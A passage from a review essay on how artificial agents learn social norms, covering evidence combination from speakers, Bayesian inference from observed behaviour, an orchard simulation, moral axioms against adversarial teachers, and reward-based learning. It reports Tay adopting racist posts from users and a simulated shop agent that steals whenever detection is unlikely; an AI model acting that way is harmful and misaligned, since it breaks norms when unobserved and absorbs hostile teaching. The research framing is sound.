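| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | no data | 0–1 | 0.29–0.89 |

A single probability would not distinguish disagreement from a lack of information. Agent 1's intervals for talking and drinking in the library both have midpoints near 0.5, but people disagreed about talking, and nobody had told the agent anything about drinking.

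Agent 2 shows that a narrow interval can be misleading. For the four actions with data from both rooms, its intervals were about 0.22 wide, compared with about 0.37 for Agent 1, because it had counted some answers twice. But across the ten combinations of action and room with data, Agent 1's interval always contained the share of people who said yes, while Agent 2's did so in only four. Sarathy and colleagues had predicted that Agent 2 would have narrower intervals and different norms. A robot that used interval width to decide when to stop asking questions would stop too early whenever it had mistaken one setting for another.

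The test consisted of single runs, and the agents received questionnaire answers rather than observing people in a library. The program also learns about each action separately, so it would learn nothing about whispering from a hundred answers about talking.

### Learning from what people say

Olson and Forbus apply Dempster's rule to rules stated in ordinary English. Their program parses a sentence such as "You should not eat in the bathroom", extracts the behaviour and the place, and gives a mass of 0.9 to one of their three statuses. The other 0.1 stays uncommitted because the program treats no speaker as fully reliable. "Should" and "must" count as evidence that a behaviour is obligatory. "Can" and "may" count as evidence that it is optional, on the assumption that a speaker who thought it was obligatory would have said so.

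The program keeps a separate set of intervals for how common the behaviour is, with five answers from "never" to "continuously". In the paper's example, the program is told that people rarely eat on the bus, and it gives "rarely" an interval of 0.9 to 1. It also receives five conflicting statements about whether people should eat there. A bus driver and a sign permit it, two friends tell the program not to do it, and a stranger says that it should. "Optional" and "impermissible" both end up at about 0.47 to 0.48, which leaves unresolved whether eating on the bus is allowed.

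Assigning mass to sets of answers helps when speakers disagree only in part. One sentence in the data says you can eat in the kitchen, and another says you should. Neither "optional" nor "obligatory" gets much more than half the mass, but together they make up "permissible", which gets about 0.95. The program accepts a norm when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, so it concludes that eating in the kitchen is permissible without deciding whether it is obligatory.

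Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that express a norm or a regularity and 135 that do not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, but these questions concerned the same behaviours and places as the training sentences. The researchers had also written or simplified many of those sentences. The test therefore shows only that the program can understand and combine such sentences.

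### When one more speaker settles the matter

A well-known objection to Dempster's rule is that it gives unreasonable results when sources strongly contradict each other. The classic example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a version about norms, one speaker gives 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional", and another gives 0.99 to "obligatory" and 0.01 to "optional". "Optional" is the only answer both consider possible, so the rule gives it a mass of 1, although both thought it very unlikely.

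The robot can remedy this case by reserving a tenth of each speaker's mass as doubt. "Forbidden" and "obligatory" then get about 0.47 each, and "optional" gets 0.01. Olson and Forbus already do this by never giving a statement more than 0.9, and *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) builds such doubt into a modified version of the rule.

A second problem remains, which is that one speaker can decide a close disagreement. If a sixth speaker in the bus example also tells the program not to eat on the bus, the belief in "impermissible" jumps from 0.48 to 0.90. The program then accepts the prohibition, although half the speakers disagree with it. Much the same happens in a larger crowd. If 51 people forbid something and 50 call it optional, the belief in "impermissible" is 0.91. Each statement makes the status it names ten times as plausible relative to the others, so equal numbers of opposing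 statements cancel out, leaving only the effect of the extra one.

A Bayesian learner would get the same ratios if it started with equal priors and trusted each statement to the same degree. Doing without a prior therefore makes little difference here, and Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their method comes close to ordinary probability when every statement names a single status.

Whether this behaviour is a mistake depends on what the speakers are reporting. Dempster's rule treats them as independent witnesses to one fact, which is reasonable if the bus company has a written policy that people are trying to remember. But a social norm depends on what people in the group approve of, and if the group is evenly divided, the learner should discover that. The weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues use is better suited to this, since a split of 51 to 50 leaves the interval near the middle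 as long as reports from the two sides are mixed together.

But averaging can give too much weight to whoever spoke last. If each new answer has a fixed weight of 0.1, the latest seven answers together outweigh everything before them. This helps a robot follow a norm that is changing, but it also gives a dishonest teacher a reason to speak last. The designer can reduce the weight over time, but this makes the robot slower to notice a real change.

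The amount of discarded mass is also useful information. In the bus example with five speakers, Dempster's rule discards 99.8% of the mass. If each speaker had an independent 0.9 chance of being reliable, the chance that the reliable ones all agreed would be only about one in 480. A learner should take this as a sign that it trusts the speakers too much or that they are talking about different situations. Dempster's rule includes no response to this sign, so the designer has to add a step in which the robot asks a question or lowers its trust.

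Olson lets the learner trust some statements more than others. In one example, a visitor to an invented society hears from Karli that people don't have to wear shoes in public, and from Demarcus that they do. The visitor assigns a reliability of 0.9 to Karli's statement and 0.3 to Demarcus's, and ends up with an interval of 0.86 to 0.96 for "not required". Olson proposes that listeners estimate a speaker's reliability from how often they themselves would be truthful in the same situation. He admits that an artificial agent has no such experience, and in his experiments he set the reliability to 0.9 by hand.

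A liar can also mislead the program through repetition. If one person honestly says "you should not" and one liar then says "you may" twice, the program will accept that the behaviour is optional. Olson suggests counting only each person's most recent statement, which would stop one person from gaining weight by repetition, but not a group that had agreed on a story. It also leaves open what to do when a person means both an earlier and a later statement to hold. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) propose a logical calculus for resolving conflicts between norms, which can treat a later, narrower statement as an exception to an earlier one, much as Tan and colleagues' robot narrows a stated rule to fit past cases.

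### Corrections that identify the mistake

Some disagreements disappear once the robot knows more about the situation. "Be quiet in a patient's room" and "answer the patient's questions" conflict only if both apply at every moment. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot such as a nurse's assistant could learn from people, before it starts work, which norms apply in which situations.

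The designers first survey the community to create a starting set of norms. Each norm has a strength from −1 (strictly forbidden) to +1 (strictly required), so the robot can break a weak norm to comply with a strong one. The robot then plays a "Norm Learning Game" in text or virtual reality. It receives a task, such as taking medication to a patient, and proposes a plan, which people from the community correct.

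The corrections address three kinds of mistake. The robot may have misunderstood where it is ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), it may lack a norm ("Here, you also have to…"), or it may have given a norm the wrong strength ("It's more important to…"). If a teacher said only "no", the robot would have to guess which mistake it had made. The robot could also compare feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask them to clarify. In a divided community, this would help more than any formula for combining the teachers' answers, though people may not have the patience for many questions.

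The game is partly meant to fix a weakness in the starting survey. When 80 people had a minute to list the norms for a scene, they named on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements. The prohibitions were also less specific. Of the ten most common prohibitions per scene, only 46% were unique to that scene, compared with 87.5% of requirements. A robot cannot easily learn the missing prohibitions by watching people, because those who comply rarely show what breaking one looks like. In the game, the robot can propose forbidden actions without harming anybody.

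Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the whole method, but *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) tests a small part of it with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid of rooms. Teachers both tell the robot what to do and rate what it does. The robot learned to reach its goal with few violations. It learned faster when teachers could give feedback on whole rooms instead of individual steps, as one would expect, since feedback on a room covers every square in it. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) combine instruction and ratings in a similar way in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*.

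### Teachers who supply bad norms

None of these methods helps if the teachers agree on something harmful. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it had started posting racist and misogynistic messages. More conversations of the same kind would only have made a norm learner more confident that such messages were acceptable.

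In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) give their program five principles that no teacher can override. The principles prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and denying them access to resources, and they require helping others. Before adopting a norm from its teachers, the program checks whether its background knowledge connects the behaviour to one of these principles. For example, its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so the program rejects statements that kicking dogs is good, however many it receives.

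They tested this in an "Inverted World", using descriptions of bad behaviour from studies in moral psychology. The teachers reversed every verdict, so hitting people, talking back to a teacher and eating with one's fingers all became obligatory. The program should reject the reversed moral norms but adopt the reversed conventions, since a society could reasonably have different table manners.

| Result | With principles | Without principles |
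|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program without principles was bound to fail the moral cases because it was given only reversed verdicts. The difference between prohibitions and obligations is more informative. A prohibition on harm covers every specific way of harming someone, so a program given this principle can apply it to kicking or stealing, but an obligation to help does not make every specific way of helping obligatory, so it gave the program no grounds to reject "you should not help someone who is injured".

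The perfect score on prohibitions is also partly due to how the researchers prepared the cases and the program. When the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that matched their principles, and they added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. For a later version of the test with seven principles, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules. The program would adopt a harmful norm if nobody had entered the norm's connection to harm. It made the opposite error on the one convention it failed to adopt. It connected talking back to a teacher with harm, and no amount of teaching could then change its judgment.

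Olson argues that a learner without such principles can only be right by luck. It will acquire decent norms if it grows up among decent people, but it would have adopted cruel ones just as readily among cruel people. He openly assumes that some moral norms are objectively true. One can accept his point about luck and still worry that the designer's principles may also be wrong, since they are as fixed for the robot as its teachers' norms would have been.

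A robot can learn what a group believes without adopting those beliefs. Olson separates the two, so his program can record that a community approves of an action, use this to predict how its members will behave, and still refuse to perform the action itself.

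## Inferring norms from what others do

People only occasionally state norms or pass judgment on conduct. An agent that joins a new workplace mostly sees people working, and they rarely explain why they avoid certain things. The agent can still learn from them, because people who pass up something they want must have a reason, and when many people pass up the same thing, they probably share that reason.

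Suppose a robot watches five people walk past a plate of free biscuits in an office, and each person has a 0.2 probability of disliking biscuits. If their tastes are independent, the probability that all five dislike biscuits is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose the office has a norm that the biscuits are for visitors, and each person complies with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows their own taste. Each person then walks past with probability 0.92, and all five do so with probability 0.66. The norm makes what the robot saw about 2,000 times as probable as it would be if taste alone explained it, which is enough to raise a prior of 0.01 for the norm to 0.95. Seeing only one person walk past would raise it to 0.04.

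This works only if the robot watches different people. If one person walks past the biscuits five times, disliking biscuits would explain all five occasions, so the ratio in favour of the norm cannot exceed 5. Even many different people may share a reason other than a norm, such as the biscuits being stale.

### Norms and desires as rival explanations

Xuan Tan, first author on the ownership robot paper, went on to study whether people reason like this. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, treat norms as causes of behaviour that everyone in a setting shares, and desires as causes that belong to individuals. They compared three models of how people might think the two interact. In the first, norms change what people want and also affect their actions directly. In the second, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms do not change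 desires. In the third, norms affect actions only by changing desires.

Tan and Ong had 200 American participants read two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and an onlooker either asks the diner to return it or keeps quiet. In the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper, and an onlooker either objects or doesn't. Four groups estimated the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was in the first place and how likely someone who did not want to return a tray was to return it anyway. A fifth group of about 50 judged how likely the norm and the desires were after each action. Tan and Ong then correlated each model's predictions with the fifth group's average answers.

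| Model | Returning trays | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm and desires are independent causes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm works only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the model in the top row, partly because participants, when asked directly, said that a norm makes people want to comply and also makes them more likely to comply whether or not they want to. But in the tray story, this model predicted the final judgments less well than its two rivals and no better than a model without norms. The clear support for it comes from the littering story, where the norm opposes what the pedestrian wants to do.

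Participants' belief in the norm fell when the diner left the tray and rose again when the onlooker asked for it back. So they combined what two people in different roles had done, rather than just counting violations. Each story had only two people, so the experiment did not test how belief builds up over a crowd. The norms were also familiar, and many participants were sure of them before anyone had acted. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar setting, where people would have no idea what the norms might be.

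### Learning from compliance and violation together

Computer scientists call this task *norm identification*, and their early methods each used only one kind of evidence. Savarimuthu and colleagues looked for what tended to come before a sanction, which works poorly when nearly everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi looked for situations that agents always avoided or always reached, so their method works poorly when some agents misbehave. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016, after a short version in 2015) combined the two ideas in one calculation.

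The agents travel through a network of 35 points. A norm might forbid a point, require agents to pass through it, or specify which point they must go to next from there. The observer knows each agent's goal and possible routes. For every candidate norm, it tracks the odds that the norm holds, compared with there being no norms.

For example, suppose four routes lead to a goal, and a candidate norm forbids a point that lies on two of them. With no norm, a traveller picks each route with probability 0.25. If the norm exists and travellers follow it 90% of the time and ignore it otherwise, they take each allowed route with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475 and each forbidden route with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Seeing someone take an allowed route therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.9, and seeing someone take a forbidden route multiplies them by 0.1. If the norm left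 only one route open, seeing someone take that route would multiply the odds by 3.7, which is another example of the size principle.

The observer then takes sanctions into account. It can recognise a sanction, as a foreigner can recognise an angry gesture, but can't tell which norm it enforces. In the experiments, other agents noticed 99% of violations and sanctioned 99% of those they noticed, and there was a 1% chance at each step that somebody would punish the traveller for an unrelated reason. A sanction at the forbidden point therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.02. Since the traveller's choice of route has already multiplied the odds by 0.1, a violation raises them about tenfold overall if it draws a sanction and lowers them by a factor of about 500 if it doesn't. The judgments of Tan and Ong's participants moved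 in the same directions.

Silence is strong evidence against a norm here only because the paper's settings make sanctions almost certain. If others reacted to one violation in ten, silence would multiply the odds that a norm exists by only 0.9. A robot using the paper's settings in a household where people are too polite to react to most violations would conclude from one ignored violation that no norm existed.

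Cranefield and colleagues had the observer adopt the 18 highest-ranked norms, even those less likely than no norm at all, although only seven norms were real. They measured how the observer would then behave using precision, the share of its own plans that comply with the real norms, and recall, the share of compliant plans that it is still willing to use. The table shows both after 20 observations.

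| Share of travellers ignoring the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

The method copes well with misbehaviour, learning a good deal from sanctions even when nobody tries to comply (bottom row). The earlier methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly every legitimate plan. After 20 observations, the plan-based method scored zero on both measures at every level of compliance, and the sanction-based one never exceeded 5% recall. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may put the older methods at a disadvantage, because the norms were written in the new method's language.

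The precision of 65% is less reassuring, because about a third of the agent's plans still break a norm. Watching others for longer mainly taught the agent what it was allowed to do and barely improved precision. With nearly full compliance, precision was already 63% after one observation, while recall rose from 43% to 96% with further observations.

### Searching a language of rules

Cranefield and colleagues could list all 1,932 of their candidate norms, but a complete list becomes impossible once rules can contain conditions within conditions. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many rules and gives each a prior probability. "No norm" gets a prior of 0.5, and short, general rules get higher priors than long, specific ones.

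The program explores this language using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method of random search. It starts from a randomly generated rule and replaces part of it with a newly generated part. It then chooses randomly between the new rule and the old one, with odds that depend on how well each explains the observations and how probable each was beforehand. After many repetitions, it should have spent the most time on the most probable rules.

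The test uses a simulated robot arm, loosely based on the ownership robot, that clears blocks into three zones. Under the hidden norm, once a red block has gone to zone 1, the next block must go to zone 2, except that square blocks may also go to zone 3. When a norm allows only one zone, a compliant robot always chooses it, whereas a robot without norms would choose it a third of the time. If everybody complies, each move to which such a norm applies therefore triples the norm's odds.

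When robots ignored the norm in at most a quarter of the observed tasks, the most probable rule was the real norm or an equivalent one. Above that rate, "no norm" sometimes explained the data better than the real norm did. An observer that followed the rule the search had visited most often would still have behaved well, with precision between 0.77 and 0.98 at every violation rate tested, up to 55%.

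Cranefield and Dhiman also found that separate searches did not reach the same answer. The standard statistic for checking this should fall towards 1 as searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The program could therefore find a good rule, but the probabilities it gave were not reliable. A household robot would need reliable probabilities to decide whether to ask someone. The test also used only one norm, and the observer was given in advance the rate at which robots would ignore it.

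### A newcomer in the orchard

Learning norms in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard simulation is closer to joining a working community, because the agents have goals of their own and following some norms leaves them worse off. Every agent gains a reward of 1 for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents know the norms, and a newcomer watches them while collecting apples itself.

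The newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Oldenburg and Tan generated these by combining a few conditions, such as whether a square holds apples, who owns it, how dirty the river is, and whether an agent is a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". Some of the resulting norms, such as "don't move while facing East", make no sense in an orchard. Each candidate starts with a probability of 0.05. In the main experiment, two of the prohibitions and three of the obligations are real, including duties to clean the river and to pay the cleaner.

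To learn from an action, the newcomer needs to know how probable the action would be with and without a given norm. It works this out by planning from the other agent's point of view. If the agent has no active obligation, the newcomer assumes that it is collecting apples while avoiding penalties for breaking prohibitions. If an obligation has been triggered, the newcomer assumes that the agent is trying to fulfil it. The planning gives each possible action a value Q, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after it, minus any penalties. The newcomer turns these values into probabilities:

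P(action | norm) ∝ exp(Q of the action under the norm)

The exponential makes better actions more probable while allowing for mistakes. The newcomer then updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule.

Suppose entering a neighbour's plot is worth 1 to an agent, staying out is worth 0, and a norm against entering would impose a penalty of 3. These numbers are invented; the paper used a penalty of 1, with which each observation would shift the odds less. Without the norm, the agent stays out with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the norm, entering is worth −2, so the agent stays out with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Seeing the agent stay out therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3, while seeing it enter multiplies them by 0.12/0.73, or about 0.16.

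| What the newcomer sees | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| Three agents stay out | 0.65 |
| Three stay out, one enters | 0.23 |
| Five stay out | 0.95 |

The newcomer adopts a norm once its probability reaches 0.95, so five abstentions in a row would be just enough. Each abstention is stronger evidence when the plot is more tempting. Staying out would multiply the odds of a norm by 10.5 if entering were worth 3, but by only 1.3 if entering were worth −1.

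### What makes the calculation manageable

The newcomer assumes that all the other agents follow the same norms and know them for certain. It can therefore pool observations of different agents as evidence about one set of rules, without having to work out what each agent believes about the norms or thinks the others believe.

Any combination of the 68 norms could be in force, which still leaves 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possibilities, too many to track. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a *mean-field approximation*, in which the newcomer keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if no other norm existed, so it maintains only 68 numbers.

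This saves a lot of computation but makes the learner too confident in norms that explain the same behaviour. Suppose the candidates include "stay out of your neighbour's plots" and "stay off squares with apples in your neighbour's plots", and the newcomer sees agents stay off such squares ten times. Either norm alone would explain this. A learner that considered both together would be almost certain that at least one was real, but would give each a probability of only about one half (if breaking both at once carried no greater penalty than breaking one). Under the approximation, all ten observations count fully towards each norm, and the newcomer ends up practically certain of both.

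### More observations, more false norms

Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times, for 300 steps per run. The newcomer became confident of most of the real norms within that time, whereas trial-and-error learning without a model of the world takes millions of steps. But the newcomer also adopted many norms that nobody followed. Recall is the share of the five real norms that it adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real. The last column is a rough estimate from these averages.

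| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

By the end, the newcomer had adopted about four real norms and nine false ones. The longer it watched, the more it overgeneralised, so more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

Oldenburg and Tan identify two causes. One is that the newcomer mistook facts about the orchard for norms. For example, it often concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The others never did so, but only because their regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". An office robot that had never seen anyone use the stairs after midnight could make the same mistake by concluding that doing so is forbidden.

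The other cause is overlap between rules. A cleaner who cleans whenever the river is more than 30% dirty also cleans whenever it is more than 40% dirty, so the newcomer learned both rules. This error is often harmless, since an agent that follows the stricter rule will never break the looser one. Counting rules therefore overstates how badly the newcomer would behave. The behavioural measures that Cranefield and colleagues used would have shown how often its extra norms stopped it from doing something legitimate.

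The newcomer's model of mistakes may be a third cause. Each agent picks the highest-value action when it plans for itself, but the newcomer expects others to choose a worse one fairly often. In the example where entering a plot is a nuisance worth −1, it expects an agent without norms to enter 27% of the time, so when agents keep staying out, it takes their consistency as evidence of a norm. Each observation is weak evidence, but 20 of them can raise the probability of a norm from 0.05 to 0.95, and three agents perform 900 actions in 300 steps. A learner that expected fewer mistakes might infer fewer norms against things that nobody wanted to do anyway.

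The newcomer also missed a real norm. It gave the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner with apples, and it often failed to pay in time. The newcomer often took these failures as evidence that the obligation did not exist. People still think that someone who tries and fails to repay a loan was obliged to repay it. To do the same, a norm learner would need to recognise when an agent was trying to comply, perhaps from the direction it was running.

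### Passing norms on

The five norms helped the group collect more apples in total, and fewer fields dried out. The duty to clean the river made a large difference, while prohibitions on picking apples where few were left had little effect because nobody ate the apples they saved.

Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether the norms would persist after their original followers died. Six agents lived in the orchard, two in each role, and three of them began with the norms. When an agent died, a newcomer with no particular beliefs replaced it. Over three generations, the prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably persist when agents lived 600 steps, though a single newcomer had learned most of them within 300 steps.

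One reason is that fewer agents display an obligation. All six agents can show that they stay off certain squares, but only the two cleaners can show that cleaners must clean, so a young cleaner has only the old one to learn from.

The other reason is that each agent in this experiment drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, in proportion to how probable it thought them, instead of waiting until a norm's probability reached 0.95. This works for prohibitions, which an agent can follow for ten steps and then drop. But an agent that needs 20 steps to fulfil an obligation, and gives it a probability of 0.7, will draw it twice in a row only 49% of the time. If it doesn't draw the obligation the second time, it gives up halfway and goes back to picking apples. The other agents see that the obligation wasn't fulfilled and think it less probable, so they draw it less often too.

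The assumption that everyone knows the norms makes this worse. A young agent mistakes an old agent's doubts for expert knowledge that no such duty exists. The assumption can also make weak evidence look strong. If two agents learned a rule by watching a third, a newcomer counts all three as independent experts, although two know only what they saw the third do.

### Norms that nobody started with

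In the last experiment, three agents began with no norms, and each assumed that the others knew some. Every 15 steps, each agent drew a few norms to try. When the others saw it comply with a norm, they became slightly more confident that the norm existed and tried it more often themselves. The agents thus came to agree on norms without anyone proposing or enforcing them.

Many of the norms were useless. "Don't move while facing East" emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. A ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty emerged in 8, as did a more useful duty for egalitarian agents to clean the river. (The paper prints the last two rates as "0.61%", but 8 of 13 is about 61%.) Oldenburg and Tan think the useless norms probably emerged because their agents assign a penalty to breaking any norm they believe in, whether or not it does any good. They expect better norms from agents that consider a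 norm's benefits before complying.

Human groups also keep useless norms. Wynn and colleagues cite work showing that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, and they give dress codes and greeting rituals as examples. The orchard agents show that enforcement isn't always necessary, but their designers had given them a built-in preference for complying. Without it, the agents would have had no reason to stop moving when they faced East.

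Some evidence suggests that people also settle on norms by assuming they share one. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, had pairs of people swap places in a simulated corridor three squares wide. Both earned a bonus if they reached opposite ends at the same moment, so they had to pass each other on different rows. The researchers compared two kinds of simulated player. One inferred which norm the pair seemed to be following and stuck to it. The other predicted its partner's next move and chose any row that would avoid a collision.

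The difference shows after a round in which one player has used the middle row and the other the top. The bottom row is then as good for each player as the row they just used. If both choose at random between those two options, they keep the same rows only a quarter of the time, and they collide on the bottom row another quarter of the time. Human players changed rows in only 14% of rounds, close to the rate for the player that looked for a norm. They collided more often than that player but less often than the one that did not look for a norm. They also had a simpler problem than the agents in the orchard, because they wanted the same outcome and had seen exactly the same events.

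### What the observer has to know already

In the orchard, the newcomer knows that an apple is worth 1 to every agent. It never has to decide whether an agent is obeying a norm or just doesn't like apples, the question Tan and Ong began with. A robot in an office would have to decide this. If it assumed that everyone wanted a biscuit, it would see a few dieters turn one down and take that as strong evidence of a norm. A learner could estimate tastes and norms together, as Tan and Ong's models do, but it would need to see many different people, and preferably the same people in places where the norm does not apply.

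The newcomer also sees everything every agent does. People are more likely to break norms when they think nobody is looking, so a robot that sees only part of a house will tend to miss violations more often than compliance. In the worked example, an observer that missed the one agent who entered the plot would put the norm at 0.65 instead of 0.23. Cranefield and colleagues' observer can work with part of a journey only if that part has no gaps.

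The list of 68 candidates includes all five real norms, so the newcomer always had the right hypotheses available. If a real norm had been missing from the list, such as leaving the last apple for the oldest agent, the newcomer could only have spread its belief over listed norms that made similar predictions. A grammar like the one Cranefield and Dhiman used would postpone this problem, but somebody would still have to choose its vocabulary. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could propose candidate norms with suitable priors, or judge whether an action complies with a norm written in ordinary English, but they did not test either idea.

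Changing norms pose a different problem, because past evidence slows an observer's response to new evidence. With the factors in the worked example, an observer that has seen agents stay out of a plot 100 times would need to see about 65 entries before its belief fell back to where it started. Sarathy and colleagues' weighted average would adapt much faster. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews work on norm identification, and its research questions include how to adapt to drifting norms without learning everything again, how to tell one agent's personal norms from society's, and how to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces.

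Later work has more often reused the orchard's assumptions than relaxed them. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the same idea to medical agents, which infer norms from behaviour that does not seem to benefit whoever does it. After each update, an agent multiplies its belief in a norm by a factor that reflects how well the norm appears to work, then rescales its beliefs so they add up to one.

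Both steps are questionable for social norms. Whether a rule works well is different from whether people follow it, and an agent that confused the two would be slow to learn a pointless dress code that everyone around it enforced. Making the beliefs add up to one also treats the norms as mutually exclusive, so an agent could never be confident of two norms at once. The orchard newcomer has the opposite problem, because it can become certain of any number of overlapping norms.

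In experiments with language-model agents, Wynn and colleagues found that arbitrary rules with unexplained sanctions were especially hard to learn from observation alone. An observer cannot resolve some doubts just by watching. If nobody in the orchard ever moves while facing East, more watching will only make the newcomer more certain that doing so is forbidden, even if it isn't. The newcomer could test this by taking one step and seeing whether anyone objects, but if the norm is real, that step would break it.

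## Learning norms through reward and punishment

An agent can learn norms by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, instead of only watching others. It tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty after each, and gradually shifts its policy towards the actions that have brought the most reward. If violations carry a penalty, the agent can learn to follow a norm without storing any rule.

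### How a penalty changes behaviour

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every mug it clears, and a person takes away 3 points whenever they see it take Casey's. A simple reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After each attempt, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The robot has learned from clearing other mugs to expect 1 point for clearing Casey's too. Each time the person catches it, it gets 1 − 3 = −2 points, so its estimate falls to 0.7, 0.43, 0.19 and then −0.03. Leaving the mug alone is worth 0, so the robot breaks the norm four times before it prefers to comply. It will probably break the norm again later, because reinforcement learners usually keep trying other actions in case one earns more points.

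Let g be the gain from a violation, L the penalty and p the probability that somebody notices. A violation is worth g − pL on average, so the robot violates the norm whenever g exceeds pL. If the person noticed fewer than one in three of its violations, it would go on taking Casey's mug indefinitely. The robot has learned the expected penalty for taking the mug, but it hasn't learned that it must not take it.

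Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate this with a simulated shop. A trinket is worth 60 points to the agent and costs 30, and the agent loses 100 points if the shop catches it stealing. Buying the trinket earns 30 points and stealing it earns 60 − 100p on average, where p is the probability of being caught, so the agent steals if p is below 30%. If the shop raised the price to 50, the agent would steal whenever p was below 50%, although the norm against theft would be the same.

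An agent that ends up honest may steal many times first. When 40% of thefts are detected, buying earns an average of 10 points more than stealing. But a single theft either earns 60 points or loses 40, so the agent would need about a hundred thefts to estimate their average value to within about 5 points.

Philosophers and psychologists make a similar distinction between complying with a norm for its own sake and complying for some further reason. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring this difference by how much a person's compliance depends on external reward. By that measure, the agent in the shop complies for purely external reasons. People probably have mixed motives, and some people would also steal if nobody were watching.

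### Limits that no gain can buy off

An enormous penalty would deter theft, but it would also make the robot avoid anything that might lead to a violation by accident. With a penalty of a million points, theft would raise the expected score only if the shop caught fewer than one thief in 33,000. But if clearing the other mugs carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking over Casey's, the robot would lose 100 points on average with each attempt and earn 1, so it would stop clearing mugs.

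With a constraint, by contrast, the agent first discards the actions that violate the norm, however much it would gain from them, and then picks the most rewarding of the rest. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a grid with two goals, one of which is off limits. An ordinary reinforcement learner would head for the forbidden goal because it is easier to reach, but an agent with the norm built in goes to the other one, without ever having to visit the forbidden goal to learn this. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* likewise distinguishes enforcement by a controller that stops forbidden actions from enforcement by rewards and penalties.

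Blocking an action cannot replace learning the norm, because someone must first identify the action as forbidden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes an intermediate approach, in which a logic program checks each action against stated norms and a second reward function records violations separately from the task reward. A designer can then have the agent minimise violations first and consider the task only afterwards.

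Strict priority has the same drawback as an enormous penalty, since a robot that puts compliance first will give up any amount of useful work to avoid a tiny risk. Designers therefore often set a tolerance, such as "at most one violation in a thousand tasks". Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is a poor way to enforce such a limit. They compare two problems, in which f measures how badly the agent does its task, v how much it violates the norm, and ε how much violation is acceptable:

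constraint: make f as small as possible while v ≤ ε

fixed penalty: make f + c × v as small as possible

In their example, the agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2, with f = cos x and v = sin x. The table shows the results with a limit of 0.6.

| Method | Task loss f | Violation v |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint, v ≤ 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Any fixed penalty weight below 1 | 0 | 1 |
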